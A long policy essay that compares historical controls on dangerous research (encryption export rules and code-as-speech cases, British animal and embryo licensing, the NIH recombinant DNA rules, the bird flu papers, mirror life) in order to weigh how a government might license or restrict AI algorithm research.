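US export rules treated printed code differently from code on a disk. In 1994 the State Department decided that Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography* could be exported without a licence, but that a floppy disk with the same programs needed one, even though people abroad could type the programs in from the book. Supporters of the encryption program PGP later exported its code in printed volumes and scanned them in Europe.

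Phil Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, was the best-known target of an investigation. Friends put his program on the internet in June 1991, and people abroad were soon using it. The authorities investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then, convicting Zimmermann could not have recalled the copies already distributed.

The rules also encouraged companies to move work abroad. RSA Data Security, the company that sold the MIT inventors' system, opened an Australian subsidiary staffed by local programmers, whose software did not need an American licence. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. American companies complained that the rules lost them sales without making anyone safer. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export ordinary commercial products with keys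 of any length to most countries, usually after a single technical review. It also let people post freely available source code as long as they told officials where it was.

The controls did slow the adoption of strong encryption. For most of the 1990s, ordinary software in much of the world used weak keys by default. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys, because the sites still supported them. But the controls affected products far more than ideas, so their success in weakening foreign software would give little reassurance to a government that wanted to keep an algorithm from spreading.

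### The same discoveries in secret and in public

Scientists at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography before the Americans, but their papers were secret. In the system the scientists wanted to replace, two people needed to share a secret key before they could exchange encrypted messages, and armies had to deliver huge numbers of keys by courier.

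The solution is short enough to demonstrate by hand. Alice and Bob publicly agree on the numbers 17 and 3. Alice secretly chooses 5, and Bob secretly chooses 7. Each raises 3 to the power of the secret number, divides by 17 and sends the other the remainder:

Alice sends 3^5 mod 17 = 5

Bob sends 3^7 mod 17 = 11

Each then raises the number received to the power of his or her own secret:

Alice computes 11^5 mod 17 = 10

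Bob computes 5^7 mod 17 = 10

They now share the key 10, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper could work out the key with numbers this small, but with numbers hundreds of digits long the calculation becomes impractical for any ordinary computer.

| Idea | At GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Two people can communicate securely without first sharing a secret | James Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976; Merkle, published in 1978 |
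| A system based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers (RSA) | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977, published in 1978 |
| Key exchange using powers, as in the example | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

Cocks had been at GCHQ for only a few weeks when a colleague described Ellis's problem to him, and he found his answer in one evening. GCHQ kept all three discoveries secret until December 1997. Academics who did not know of the British work made the same discoveries roughly three to seven years later. The secrecy did not noticeably delay them, because they were not relying on that work.

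Ellis and Diffie also had different motives, since Ellis wanted to solve a problem of military supply and Diffie was thinking about ordinary people who would use computer networks. When a problem matters to several groups and its solution is compact, hiding one group's answer may achieve very little. A highly efficient learning algorithm would probably meet both conditions, though we can't tell from a single case how often separate groups find the same solution.

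Secrecy orders could not have kept Stanford's and MIT's cryptographic methods secret either, because the inventors had published them before the universities applied for patents. The patent office granted Stanford's patent in 1980 and MIT's in 1983.

### Whether computer code is speech

Export licensing led to two important court cases. The first began when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it, and he sued in 1995. He argued that the rule was a prior restraint, like the order against *The Progressive*.

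A federal district court agreed with him, as did two of three judges at the Ninth Circuit appeals court in May 1999. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and did not allow proper court review. The judges stressed that they were not ruling that all software is expressive.

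That opinion has little legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it later that year to rehear the case with a larger group of judges. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The case returned to the district court, which dismissed it in 2003 after officials said they did not intend to enforce the rules against Bernstein.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the export rules on encryption because he wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit decided that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a means of exchanging ideas about programming. But the judges said that courts should consider what a program can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. They left the export rules in place and sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new version of the rules.

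This qualification mattered in a third decision, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). The Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but still upheld an order forbidding a website to post it. The order was aimed at the program's function, which was to let people copy films. A judge could treat a working program for a dangerous learning algorithm the same way.

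### The legal risks of classifying AI research

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these cases to government approval for the release of AI models and to a system for classifying AI research as secret. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them with each other, but probably not model weights, because these are instructions to a machine that no human can read as an argument.

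Their support for the distinction is rather weak. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and rely on the Ninth Circuit's opinion in Bernstein's case to argue that such code is unprotected. They acknowledge that the opinion does not bind other courts. But the comparison matters less for controls on research, since the interesting part of a new learning algorithm is the part they expect courts to protect.

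Mark and Scher expect courts to apply the Pentagon Papers test of irreparable damage to classified research. Calling a paper secret would not be enough to stop its publication, because the government would still need a court order. The government could instead prosecute the author afterwards, but a public trial might reveal more of the secret. For this reason, agencies often prefer to punish leaks through internal discipline, but they cannot discipline someone who does not work for them.

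They also point out that in 2025 nobody had demonstrated AI causing destruction comparable to an atomic bomb's. The hacking incidents of 2026 might help persuade a judge that advanced AI is dangerous, but they would not prove that publishing a particular algorithm leads directly to catastrophe.

Mark and Scher are more optimistic about licensing the release of models, which they call an administrative prior restraint. Courts can accept this kind of rule if it has four safeguards:

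- clear standards for approval and refusal
- prompt decisions
- access to judicial review
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

If the rule restricts speech because of its content, the government must also show that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test known as strict scrutiny. Content-neutral rules face a milder test. Mark and Scher find some encouragement in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching negotiation and law to designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States, so a court might also accept a danger from AI that is still some way off.

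But *Holder* concerned help given to named foreign organisations, and the Court left people free to speak independently on the same subjects. A publicly posted paper looks more like independent speech. A licence to publish algorithms would also have trouble meeting the first safeguard, because a dangerous algorithm is hard to define. If officials had to refuse permission for work that "materially advances" general AI, a judge might object to their discretion, as the judges in Bernstein's case did.

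Mark and Scher think Congress would have to authorize either scheme before any agency could run it, because courts now expect clear authority from Congress for policies this important. They worry that ordinary rule-making would be too slow for AI even with that authority, but they consider both policies sound.

### AI companies and code-breaking in 2026

AI companies have recently had to decide what to do with their own cryptographic discoveries. Anthropic's models found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and the company told HAWK's designers in June 2026. It sent advance copies of the result to the government and to industry, then announced it publicly and informed the mailing list of NIST, the US standards agency, at the same time.

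Anthropic followed a similar procedure in November with results on lattices, regular grids of points that underlie two standards meant to resist quantum computers. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the company shared the work with several outside cryptographers on 16 November. It gave drafts to the US government the same day and published the papers two weeks later. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes days of online speculation before publication that an AI company had broken the internet's encryption. Researchers considering a private review period for AI algorithms should expect rumours too.

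The new attack becomes relatively efficient as one feature of the lattice grows, but the standards keep that feature at a fixed size. Against the systems in use, it would need more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer, far more than known attacks that were already impractical. Anthropic could therefore publish the method with little risk, and others could check it. The review group welcomed the disclosure and asked AI companies to report failed attacks as well, along with the effort spent on them.

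Anthropic and OpenAI treated another set of discoveries very differently. On 2 December the NSA and two other bodies announced that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA did not identify the companies or the vulnerable algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that their researchers had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had consulted the government about what to disclose and when. They will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

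Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources saying that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's pause began in October, so it did not stop the company from releasing the lattice papers. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, is less certain that every company complied. He reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and compares the NSA's hidden role to "a secret regulatory regime".

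The NSA is considering formal rules, according to Geo News. The rules might require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, let the agency see important findings first, and make companies limit what their customers' models can do. It is not clear whether the rules would be legally binding or who would enforce them. Clearances have rarely restricted theoretical science, and the rules would be the strictest American control on cryptography since the 1990s.

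Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research instead. One source said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. The rules could also affect many of the companies' foreign experts, and some non-American cryptographers might be forbidden to see their own work. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which supports Soghoian's objection, though they have not said whether they found the same ones.

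A private request can take effect much faster than a law, and three large companies have good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the government. The same approach might work if one of them discovered a far more efficient learning algorithm, but only if the company reported the discovery. It would not cover a university group that had never spoken to the NSA.

Secrecy about a weak cipher also becomes less necessary once people replace the cipher. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to newer encryption by the middle of 2027, and once everyone has done so, methods for breaking the old cipher will be of little use for reading new messages. Messages intercepted before the change would remain vulnerable, but fewer of them would matter each year. No equivalent replacement would make a dangerous learning algorithm harmless, so a government would have to keep it secret until it found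 another defence.

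## Licences for engineers, animal experiments and embryo research

Professional licences control who may provide certain services to other people, and they seldom restrict private inquiry. A surgeon needs a licence to operate on patients, but anyone may study anatomy at home and publish a theory of cancer. Britain also licenses some research directly. Scientists there need permission for each programme of experiments on animals or human embryos, even if they have no clients.

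### Licences for people

In the United States, state boards license doctors, engineers and many other professionals. Applicants usually need a degree and supervised experience, and must pass an exam. Boards seldom inspect anyone's work afterwards and mostly rely on complaints. For example, according to the US Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), any Colorado resident can report a counsellor for offering a banned therapy, and the counsellor may face a fine, probation or the loss of their licence.

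Patients who suffer from bad treatment have good reason to complain, but an algorithm experiment has no patients, and the people it might eventually harm would probably not know about it.

The closest American attempt to license people who write algorithms began in 1998, when the Texas engineering board recognised software engineering as a branch of engineering. No licensing exam in the subject existed, so early applicants had to qualify largely on their experience.

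The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers in 1999. It considered licences premature and doubted that they would make software more reliable. A civil engineer can check a bridge against accepted rules about loads and materials, but computer scientists had not agreed on methods that would make a program comparably safe. The general engineering exam also tested subjects such as thermodynamics, which few programmers use. Critics worried that a licence would give the public false confidence.

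Supporters persisted, and ten state boards backed a national software exam, according to C+S Engineer Media's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. Candidates first sat it in 2013. NCEES, the council that sets engineering exams for the states, counted 81 candidates in the first five sittings and 19 registered for the sixth. It dropped the exam after April 2019. NSPE (2018), a society of professional engineers, reports that 15 first-time candidates took the exam in April 2017, compared with 317 for chemical engineering. The council's director of exams said that few people will sit an exam if the boards do not regulate the profession.

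Many programmers could also work legally without a licence, because most states exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products. The same exemption in an AI law would cover nearly every researcher at OpenAI or Google. If lawmakers removed the exemption, the ACM's objection would apply even more strongly, because nobody knows what a careful researcher should do differently to avoid discovering a dangerous algorithm. An exam could still test whether researchers understood security and their duty to report surprising results.

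### The fine for traffic-light mathematics

A rule about professional services can extend to private study. Oregon's law, for example, defines engineering to include "creative work requiring engineering education, training and experience", which could describe a good deal of mathematics done at home.

Mats Järlström had studied electrical engineering in Sweden but had no American engineering licence. After a red-light camera caught his wife in 2013, he spent three years analysing the standard formula for the length of a yellow light, and found that it made no allowance for drivers who have to slow down before turning. *Järlström v. Aldridge* (Beckerman, 2018), the federal court's ruling, recounts what happened after he asked the state engineering board for help. The board replied within two days that he was breaking the law by calling himself an engineer. He kept discussing his work, including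 with a television news programme, and in November 2016 the board fined him $500, partly because he had sent his critique of the formula to members of the public.

Järlström sued. The board refunded the fine and conceded that it had violated his right to free speech. In December 2018 the judge barred the board from punishing him for studying or discussing traffic lights, and struck down the rule against unlicensed people calling themselves engineers, but she left the ban on unlicensed engineering practice in place. The board had also acted against two people who had prepared engineering reports for clients, and she thought the state could probably regulate that. OSBEELS's *Judge Issues Opinion and Order in U.S. District Court for Oregon* (2019), the board's own account, says it will no longer pursue people merely for using the word "engineer".

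Järlström and others later persuaded the Institute of Transportation Engineers to re-evaluate its guidelines on signal timing, according to *Oregon Engineer's Yellow Light Theory Get the Green Light* (2019), from his lawyers at the Institute for Justice.

A state that copied this model for AI could license employees and consultants. It would have much more difficulty licensing the kind of researcher that Steven Byrnes worries about, who, like Järlström, works independently and tells everyone what she finds. The state would have a stronger case for licensing her than for licensing Järlström, because running a program is conduct as well as speech, and Järlström had only written and talked.

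### What licensed professionals may say

The Supreme Court gave professionals' speech more protection in March 2026. Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, challenged the ban. The Court decided by eight votes to one that the law, as applied to her, discriminated between viewpoints, because she could express acceptance of a gay client's orientation but could not help a client who wanted to change it. The lower courts had applied a lenient test, so the justices sent the case back for them to apply a stricter one.

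The US Supreme Court accepted that states may regulate professional conduct even when this incidentally affects speech. But a state cannot turn speech into conduct by calling it a treatment. The Court also observed that although licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications for a profession, this does not entitle a state to dictate practitioners' views. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026), the ruling will probably affect other laws on medical practice.

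This reasoning also favours licensing experiments over licensing publication. A ban on publishing efficient algorithms would not restrict only one side of a debate, so it would be less suspect than Colorado's law. But it would still restrict speech because of its content, and appeal courts have treated source code as at least partly speech. Justice Elena Kagan, who agreed with the majority, wrote separately that a law restricting content without favouring a viewpoint would raise a harder question. But she was discussing speech in doctors' and counsellors' offices, and a paper for the general public might receive more protection.

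The government could also argue that publication was part of a crime. States may punish speech that is closely connected with illegal conduct, such as an offer to sell contraband. If running an algorithm without a licence were illegal, posting its code might count as such speech. The argument would be weaker if licensed readers could use the code lawfully. In Chiles's case, the justices noted that her clients were free to do what she wanted to discuss.

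### Three licences for an animal experiment

British law on animal experiments avoids most of these problems because it regulates physical procedures. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Animal Use Statistics*, the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 protects living vertebrates other than humans, and living cephalopods such as octopuses. Scientists need permission for any experiment that may cause one of these animals at least as much pain, distress or lasting harm as properly inserting a hypodermic needle would. They can usually tell beforehand whether an experiment needs permission, and work on fruit flies never does.

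The Animals in Science Regulation Unit, part of the Home Office, issues three kinds of licence, and an experiment normally needs all of them:

| Licence | What it permits | Number at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | One person may carry out stated procedures on stated kinds of animal | 13,311 |
| Project | A programme of work may include stated procedures | 2,315 |
| Establishment | The work may take place at a stated site | 134 |

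New holders of a personal licence work under supervision until they have shown they are competent. For a project licence, inspectors weigh the expected harm to the animals against the likely benefits. They aim to review an application within 40 working days, or 55 if it is complex, and allow themselves the same time again for an application they have sent back. In 2024 the unit granted 472 new project licences and made 905 amendments to existing ones. It had the equivalent of about 34 full-time staff, 12 of them inspectors.

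The unit confirmed 146 breaches that year at 45 establishments. In 68 cases people had not kept to the project licence, often because they had misunderstood what it allowed, and in 11 they lacked the right personal licence. Most of the others concerned poor care, including failures to provide food or water. The way these breaches came to light is more relevant to AI:

| How the unit learned of the breach | Cases |
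|---|---|
| The establishment reported a possible breach | 101 |
| A project licence holder reported exceeding a limit | 36 |
| Inspectors found it during an audit | 4 |
| Other checks by the unit | 5 |

Laboratories themselves reported about 94 per cent of the known breaches. Inspectors audited 68 establishments, ten of them without warning. In a February 2026 debate, recorded in Hansard as *Animals in Science Regulation Unit*, an MP said that this could hardly count as a robust inspection system. Three-quarters of the cases ended with only advice from an inspector. Egan's petition to Parliament, *Launch a public inquiry into the regulation of animal experimentation*, claims that breaches of the Act have led to no fines or prosecutions in ten years.

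The figures are consistent with laboratories being honest, but also with laboratories hiding breaches that so few inspectors could never find. Lenient treatment probably does encourage people to come forward. American microbiologists, by contrast, learned that coming forward is risky when Thomas Butler's report of missing plague vials led to his prosecution.

The limits in a project licence are a useful model for licensing AI research. Each licence states how much suffering the scientists expect to cause. If an animal has suffered more than that, or probably has, the licence holder must tell the unit as soon as possible. The unit received 2,466 reports about this and other limits in 2024, far more than the breaches it confirmed. The rule requires scientists to notice when an experiment has gone beyond the plan, but not to predict everything correctly.

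These licences have not stopped the research. Home Office statistics record 2.54 million procedures in Great Britain in 2025, although that was the lowest number since the Act came into force. A government that wanted to prevent a discovery would need a different kind of condition.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

British law requires a licence for embryo research and also sets an absolute limit on it. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 set up the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which inspects a research centre before granting or renewing its licence, according to the HFEA's *How we regulate*. *Human embryo research*, an article by the law firm Bristows, explains that a research licence lasts up to three years and must serve one of the purposes set out in the law, such as increasing knowledge about serious disease. The HFEA's *Latest decisions on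 clinics* records a three-year renewal for a project in Coventry in July 2026.

Approval for a new kind of research can take months. In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist in London, was seeking permission to edit genes in human embryos, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) announced its approval in February 2016.

No licence can authorise keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Scientists must stop sooner if the embryo develops a primitive streak, a band of cells that marks where the body's main axis will form. The maximum prison sentence is two years for working on embryos without a licence and ten years for keeping one past the limit.

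Scientists need only a calendar and a microscope to follow the 14-day rule. It was also easy to accept in 1990, because nobody could keep an embryo alive for that long. Two teams came close in 2016 and ended their experiments because of the rule. The HFEA has since recommended extending the limit to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Lawmakers may likewise find it easiest to restrict AI abilities that nobody has yet achieved, but they would need a limit as easy to observe as the fourteenth day.

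The 14-day limit restricts how scientists obtain and keep embryos but does not prohibit learning about later development. Bristows' *Could research on 16-19 day human embryo provide insight into ban* describes a study of a preserved embryo that was past 14 days. The research was legal because the embryo had developed inside a woman's body, so the Human Tissue Act applied instead of the limit. Such specimens are rare, so they give scientists only occasional glimpses of the development that the rule prevents them from watching.

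### Cloned embryos and the Quintavalle case

The 1990 Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". In 1996 scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. This process involves no fertilisation. Read literally, the Act did not cover a human embryo made this way, so a scientist could create one without a licence.

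The Pro-Life Alliance, a campaign group that opposed cloning, wanted Parliament to address this gap. Its director, Bruno Quintavalle, asked the High Court to declare that cloned embryos were outside the Act, and won in November 2001. Within weeks Parliament passed an emergency law that banned placing such embryos in a woman's womb but did not regulate laboratory research. The Court of Appeal reversed the High Court's decision in January 2002, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the reversal in March 2003.

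Lord Bingham, who gave the leading judgment, reasoned that Parliament had meant to regulate live human embryos created outside the body, and had mentioned fertilisation only because it knew of no other way to create them. He compared this with a law about dogs, which judges could not stretch to cover cats but could apply to an animal that people came to regard as a dog only after Parliament passed the law.

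The drafters had defined what they wanted to control partly by how it was produced. Laws on AI do the same when they refer to training runs or machine learning. A brain-like algorithm might learn continuously from experience, with no separate training run whose operations anyone could count. A court that followed Lord Bingham might still apply the law if its purpose were clear. But the cloned embryo was alive and could plausibly develop like any other embryo, while a judge would see little resemblance between a toy learner and a chatbot. The two months before the first appeal also did little harm to embryo regulation, but an algorithm could spread around the world in that time.

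Parliament changed the definition in 2008 so that it no longer depends on fertilisation. It now refers to "a live human embryo", which covers cloned embryos but leaves "embryo" undefined. This matters because scientists can now use stem cells, without eggs or sperm, to make structures that resemble early embryos. British scientists generally treat these models as outside the Act, and in 2024 experts published a voluntary code for them. The HFEA's scientific advisers discussed the models and the 14-day rule that October, according to HFEA's *Minutes of Authority meeting* (2024).

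Counting days works badly for these embryo models. In 2023 a team in Israel reported one that resembled a 14-day embryo after eight days of growth. Regulators could look for particular structures instead, but a model may contain some parts of an embryo and lack others. The most direct test would be to see whether the model could develop into a baby, but no responsible scientist would try that. Regulators could not safely run the most direct test on a toy learning algorithm either.

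### A three-part licence for algorithm research

Britain's animal licences could be adapted to AI roughly as follows:

| Licence | Main conditions | How someone might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | A background check, and training in security and reporting | Work alone, or lead the project under a licensed colleague's name |
| Project | An approved plan, a compute limit and a ceiling on test scores | Describe the work as neuroscience or image recognition |
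| Facility | A responsible person, records of experiments, and inspections | Use a computer at home |

Suppose a university group wants to study how a program can learn new puzzles from very few examples. Its project licence might last three years and allow any experiment below 10^20 FLOP, as long as the program scored less than 60 per cent on an agreed set of unfamiliar puzzles. The group could change its code every day without asking anyone. If a program reached 60 per cent, the researchers would have to stop, secure the code and report the result, much as an animal researcher reports unexpected suffering. They would need an amendment to continue, which might take eight weeks at the British pace. These figures are illustrative. The test could also miss a promising algorithm that scored badly at first.

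The administrative cost looks manageable. The British unit has about one staff member for every 390 personal licences. At that ratio, about 180 officials could handle licences for the 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences. Reviewing algorithms might take several times as long as reviewing animal experiments, but a large government could still afford it.

The facility licence would fail first. In animal research, the establishment makes the other licences enforceable. Animals need cages, food and daily care, so several people usually know about the work, and most recorded breaches reach officials through the establishment. A person researching learning algorithms on a gaming graphics card needs no facility or staff, and lawmakers could not sensibly license every home computer. Once the research had moved to a home computer, nobody else would be there to check it against the project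 licence.

At a large AI company, the facility licence would remain effective for longer because much of the research still needs big clusters. The project licence would cause problems sooner. Engineers trying to make a chatbot cheaper to train might disagree with officials about whether they were studying a new learning algorithm, and the company would have a strong financial reason to say they were not.

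The researcher's licence might outlast the other two. Most researchers want salaries, grants and publications, and the institutions that provide these could refuse them to anyone without a licence. The licence could not stop someone determined to work alone at home.

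## Funders, employers and journals as enforcers

Scientists need money, equipment and somewhere to publish, and whoever supplies these can impose rules without a licensing office. American biologists have worked under such rules since 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) attached conditions to genetic research, although Congress never passed a law to back them up.

### The recombinant DNA rules

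In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to make recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined from different organisms. He planned to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that one of Berg's students described the work at a course in New York State, and that Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack feared that the tumour genes would get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff would be safe, so he postponed the work.

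By 1973 other scientists had spliced new genes into *E. coli*. In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until somebody had assessed the risks. The pause was voluntary and lasted about seven months. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, knows of no violations. In February 1975 about 150 people, 16 of them journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that the research should resume under strict conditions. An NIH committee adopted these as interim rules almost at once, and NIH issued full guidelines in mid-1976.

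The guidelines matched each class of experiment with precautions. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the physical precautions ranged from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and a shower on the way out (P4). The biological precautions included level EK2, which required scientists to use bacteria so weakened that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A committee at the scientist's institution had to approve most experiments beforehand.

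NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research, so it could enforce its rules by withholding grants. The rules also covered privately funded projects at any institution that took NIH support for this work, so university scientists couldn't avoid them by switching to private funding.

Companies without NIH money could ignore its rules on recombinant DNA research without penalty from the agency. NIH invited them to comply voluntarily and in 1980 added a procedure for reviewing their plans while protecting trade secrets. They had some reason to cooperate, since Congress was considering 16 bills on the subject and an accident might have persuaded it to pass one. The Asilomar rules suited academics better than manufacturers, and OODA Loop's *beneath the biotech boom* notes that standards for industrial products came later.

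NIH relaxed the guidelines as experience accumulated and the feared dangers did not appear, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). The agency amended them five times between December 1978 and November 1980. A statute would have been hard to amend that often.

Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, take this history as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. But it is a favourable case, because biologists gave up fairly little by complying. Most could continue their research if they used safer bacteria and better equipment. A permanent ban on the most promising experiments would have tempted many more of them to cheat.

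### What happened to people who broke the rules

The first known breach came within a year. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene. He carried the gene into bacteria on a ring of DNA that the NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan thinks Ullrich misunderstood the difference. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified ring that was less safe than the first. In May his laboratory's directors announced the result at a press conference without mentioning the breach.

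A reporter for *Science* revealed it in September. The university and NIH investigated and took no further action, but a federal judge in a later patent case doubted that they had found all the facts. The university had an obvious interest in the discovery it was responsible for policing.

The system could also penalize people who had done nothing wrong. An environmental group found that NIH had no signed agreement on file for Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist who openly called the dangers imaginary. Thomas lost access to his recombinant DNA grants for five months, until investigators concluded that he had followed the guidelines.

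Martin Cline, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), broke the rules on purpose. In May 1979 he asked a UCLA committee to let him try gene therapy on patients with sickle cell disease. A year later the committee still had not decided. In July 1980 he treated two people with thalassaemia, another inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. The Israeli authorities had approved a plan that did not involve recombinant DNA, but Cline used recombinant DNA because he thought it would work better, and told the Israeli doctors afterwards. The UCLA committee turned down his original proposal, saying he should do more experiments on mice first.

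NIH withheld $162,283 in continued funding for one of Cline's grants and placed conditions on the others. The Departmental Appeals Board upheld the penalty in *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982). NIH had supported the early stages, but Cline had paid for the foreign experiments with non-federal money. The guidelines still applied because UCLA was his sponsor. He also resigned as chair of his department. Cook-Deegan reports that Cline had to attach the investigators' report to new funding proposals for three years.

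An American licensing office would have had trouble enforcing its rules in Jerusalem or Naples. NIH could enforce its own there because Cline wanted to return to a laboratory that NIH funded. But the agency announced the penalty 18 months after he had treated the patients. A penalty that late could still deter other researchers from doing the same, but it would not help keep an algorithm from spreading.

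A funder also loses this power if it refuses to fund a subject at all. From 1980 the US government could not pay for research on in vitro fertilisation, because its regulations required approval from an ethics board that no longer existed. Private centres continued the research with patients' fees and donations. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing the field.

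### The dispute over two bird flu papers

A journal can intervene only after the research has been done. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, nearly always from birds. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had done similar work. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* notes that the US government had funded both teams. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

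The editors consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government. In December its members voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, they thought the danger of misuse outweighed the possible benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds.

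The plan was to give the full details only to people who needed them. One laboratory was Dutch and one of the journals was international, and *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that no authority was able and willing to decide who those people were. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and agreed to their publication, and both were out by the end of June. Flu researchers had meanwhile voluntarily paused such experiments, at first for 60 days and in the end for a year.

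The Dutch government had no law against publishing dangerous research, so it told Fouchier that sending his manuscript to *Science* was an export and required a licence. European export rules exempt fundamental research, and Fouchier said his work qualified. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that he could have faced six years in prison. He applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012.

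Erasmus then went to court over the principle. In September 2013 a district court ruled that the government was right to require a licence. An appeal court annulled that ruling in mid-2015, but only because Erasmus already had its licence and so had no reason to sue. The judges did not decide whether the work was fundamental research or whether the government may license a scientific paper. Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, complained of a continuing lack of clarity. In practice Dutch scientists assume that they still have to apply for a licence.

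Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity and had consulted the code when he planned the project. Van der Bruggen, who helped develop the code, told Arms Control Law that it was meant to make scientists think and could not settle whether a given experiment was acceptable.

### The campaign against mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, but living things overwhelmingly use only one of each. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They called for a halt to attempts to create one unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe, and asked funders to say they would not pay for the work, as Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation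 of "mirror life"* (2024) reported.

Public funders paid for research towards mirror life until recently. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, mentions a $4 million grant from the US National Science Foundation in 2019 to a group that wanted to build mirror cells, and earlier Chinese and European support for related projects. Several American funders, including Renaissance Philanthropy, have since said they will not support attempts to create mirror life. UKRI, the British government's research funder, has only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. A UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium, but no major scientific body had adopted it by February 2026.

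Scientists expect that creating mirror bacteria would take ten years or more without a concerted effort. In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) estimate that such an effort, costing $500 million to $1 billion, might succeed sooner. Few organisations could spend that much, so refusals by the largest funders would be a serious obstacle. Cuéllar and colleagues still worry that researchers will find another sponsor, and want governments to follow with binding rules.

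They admit that nobody has settled where the limits should be. It is easy to refuse funding for a project whose stated goal is a mirror bacterium. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, is a harder case because it could help manufacture drugs but would also bring mirror life closer. Some scientists think the warning went too far. One critic told AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, that the warning included too little on the immune system's ability to respond and the drugs that might work.

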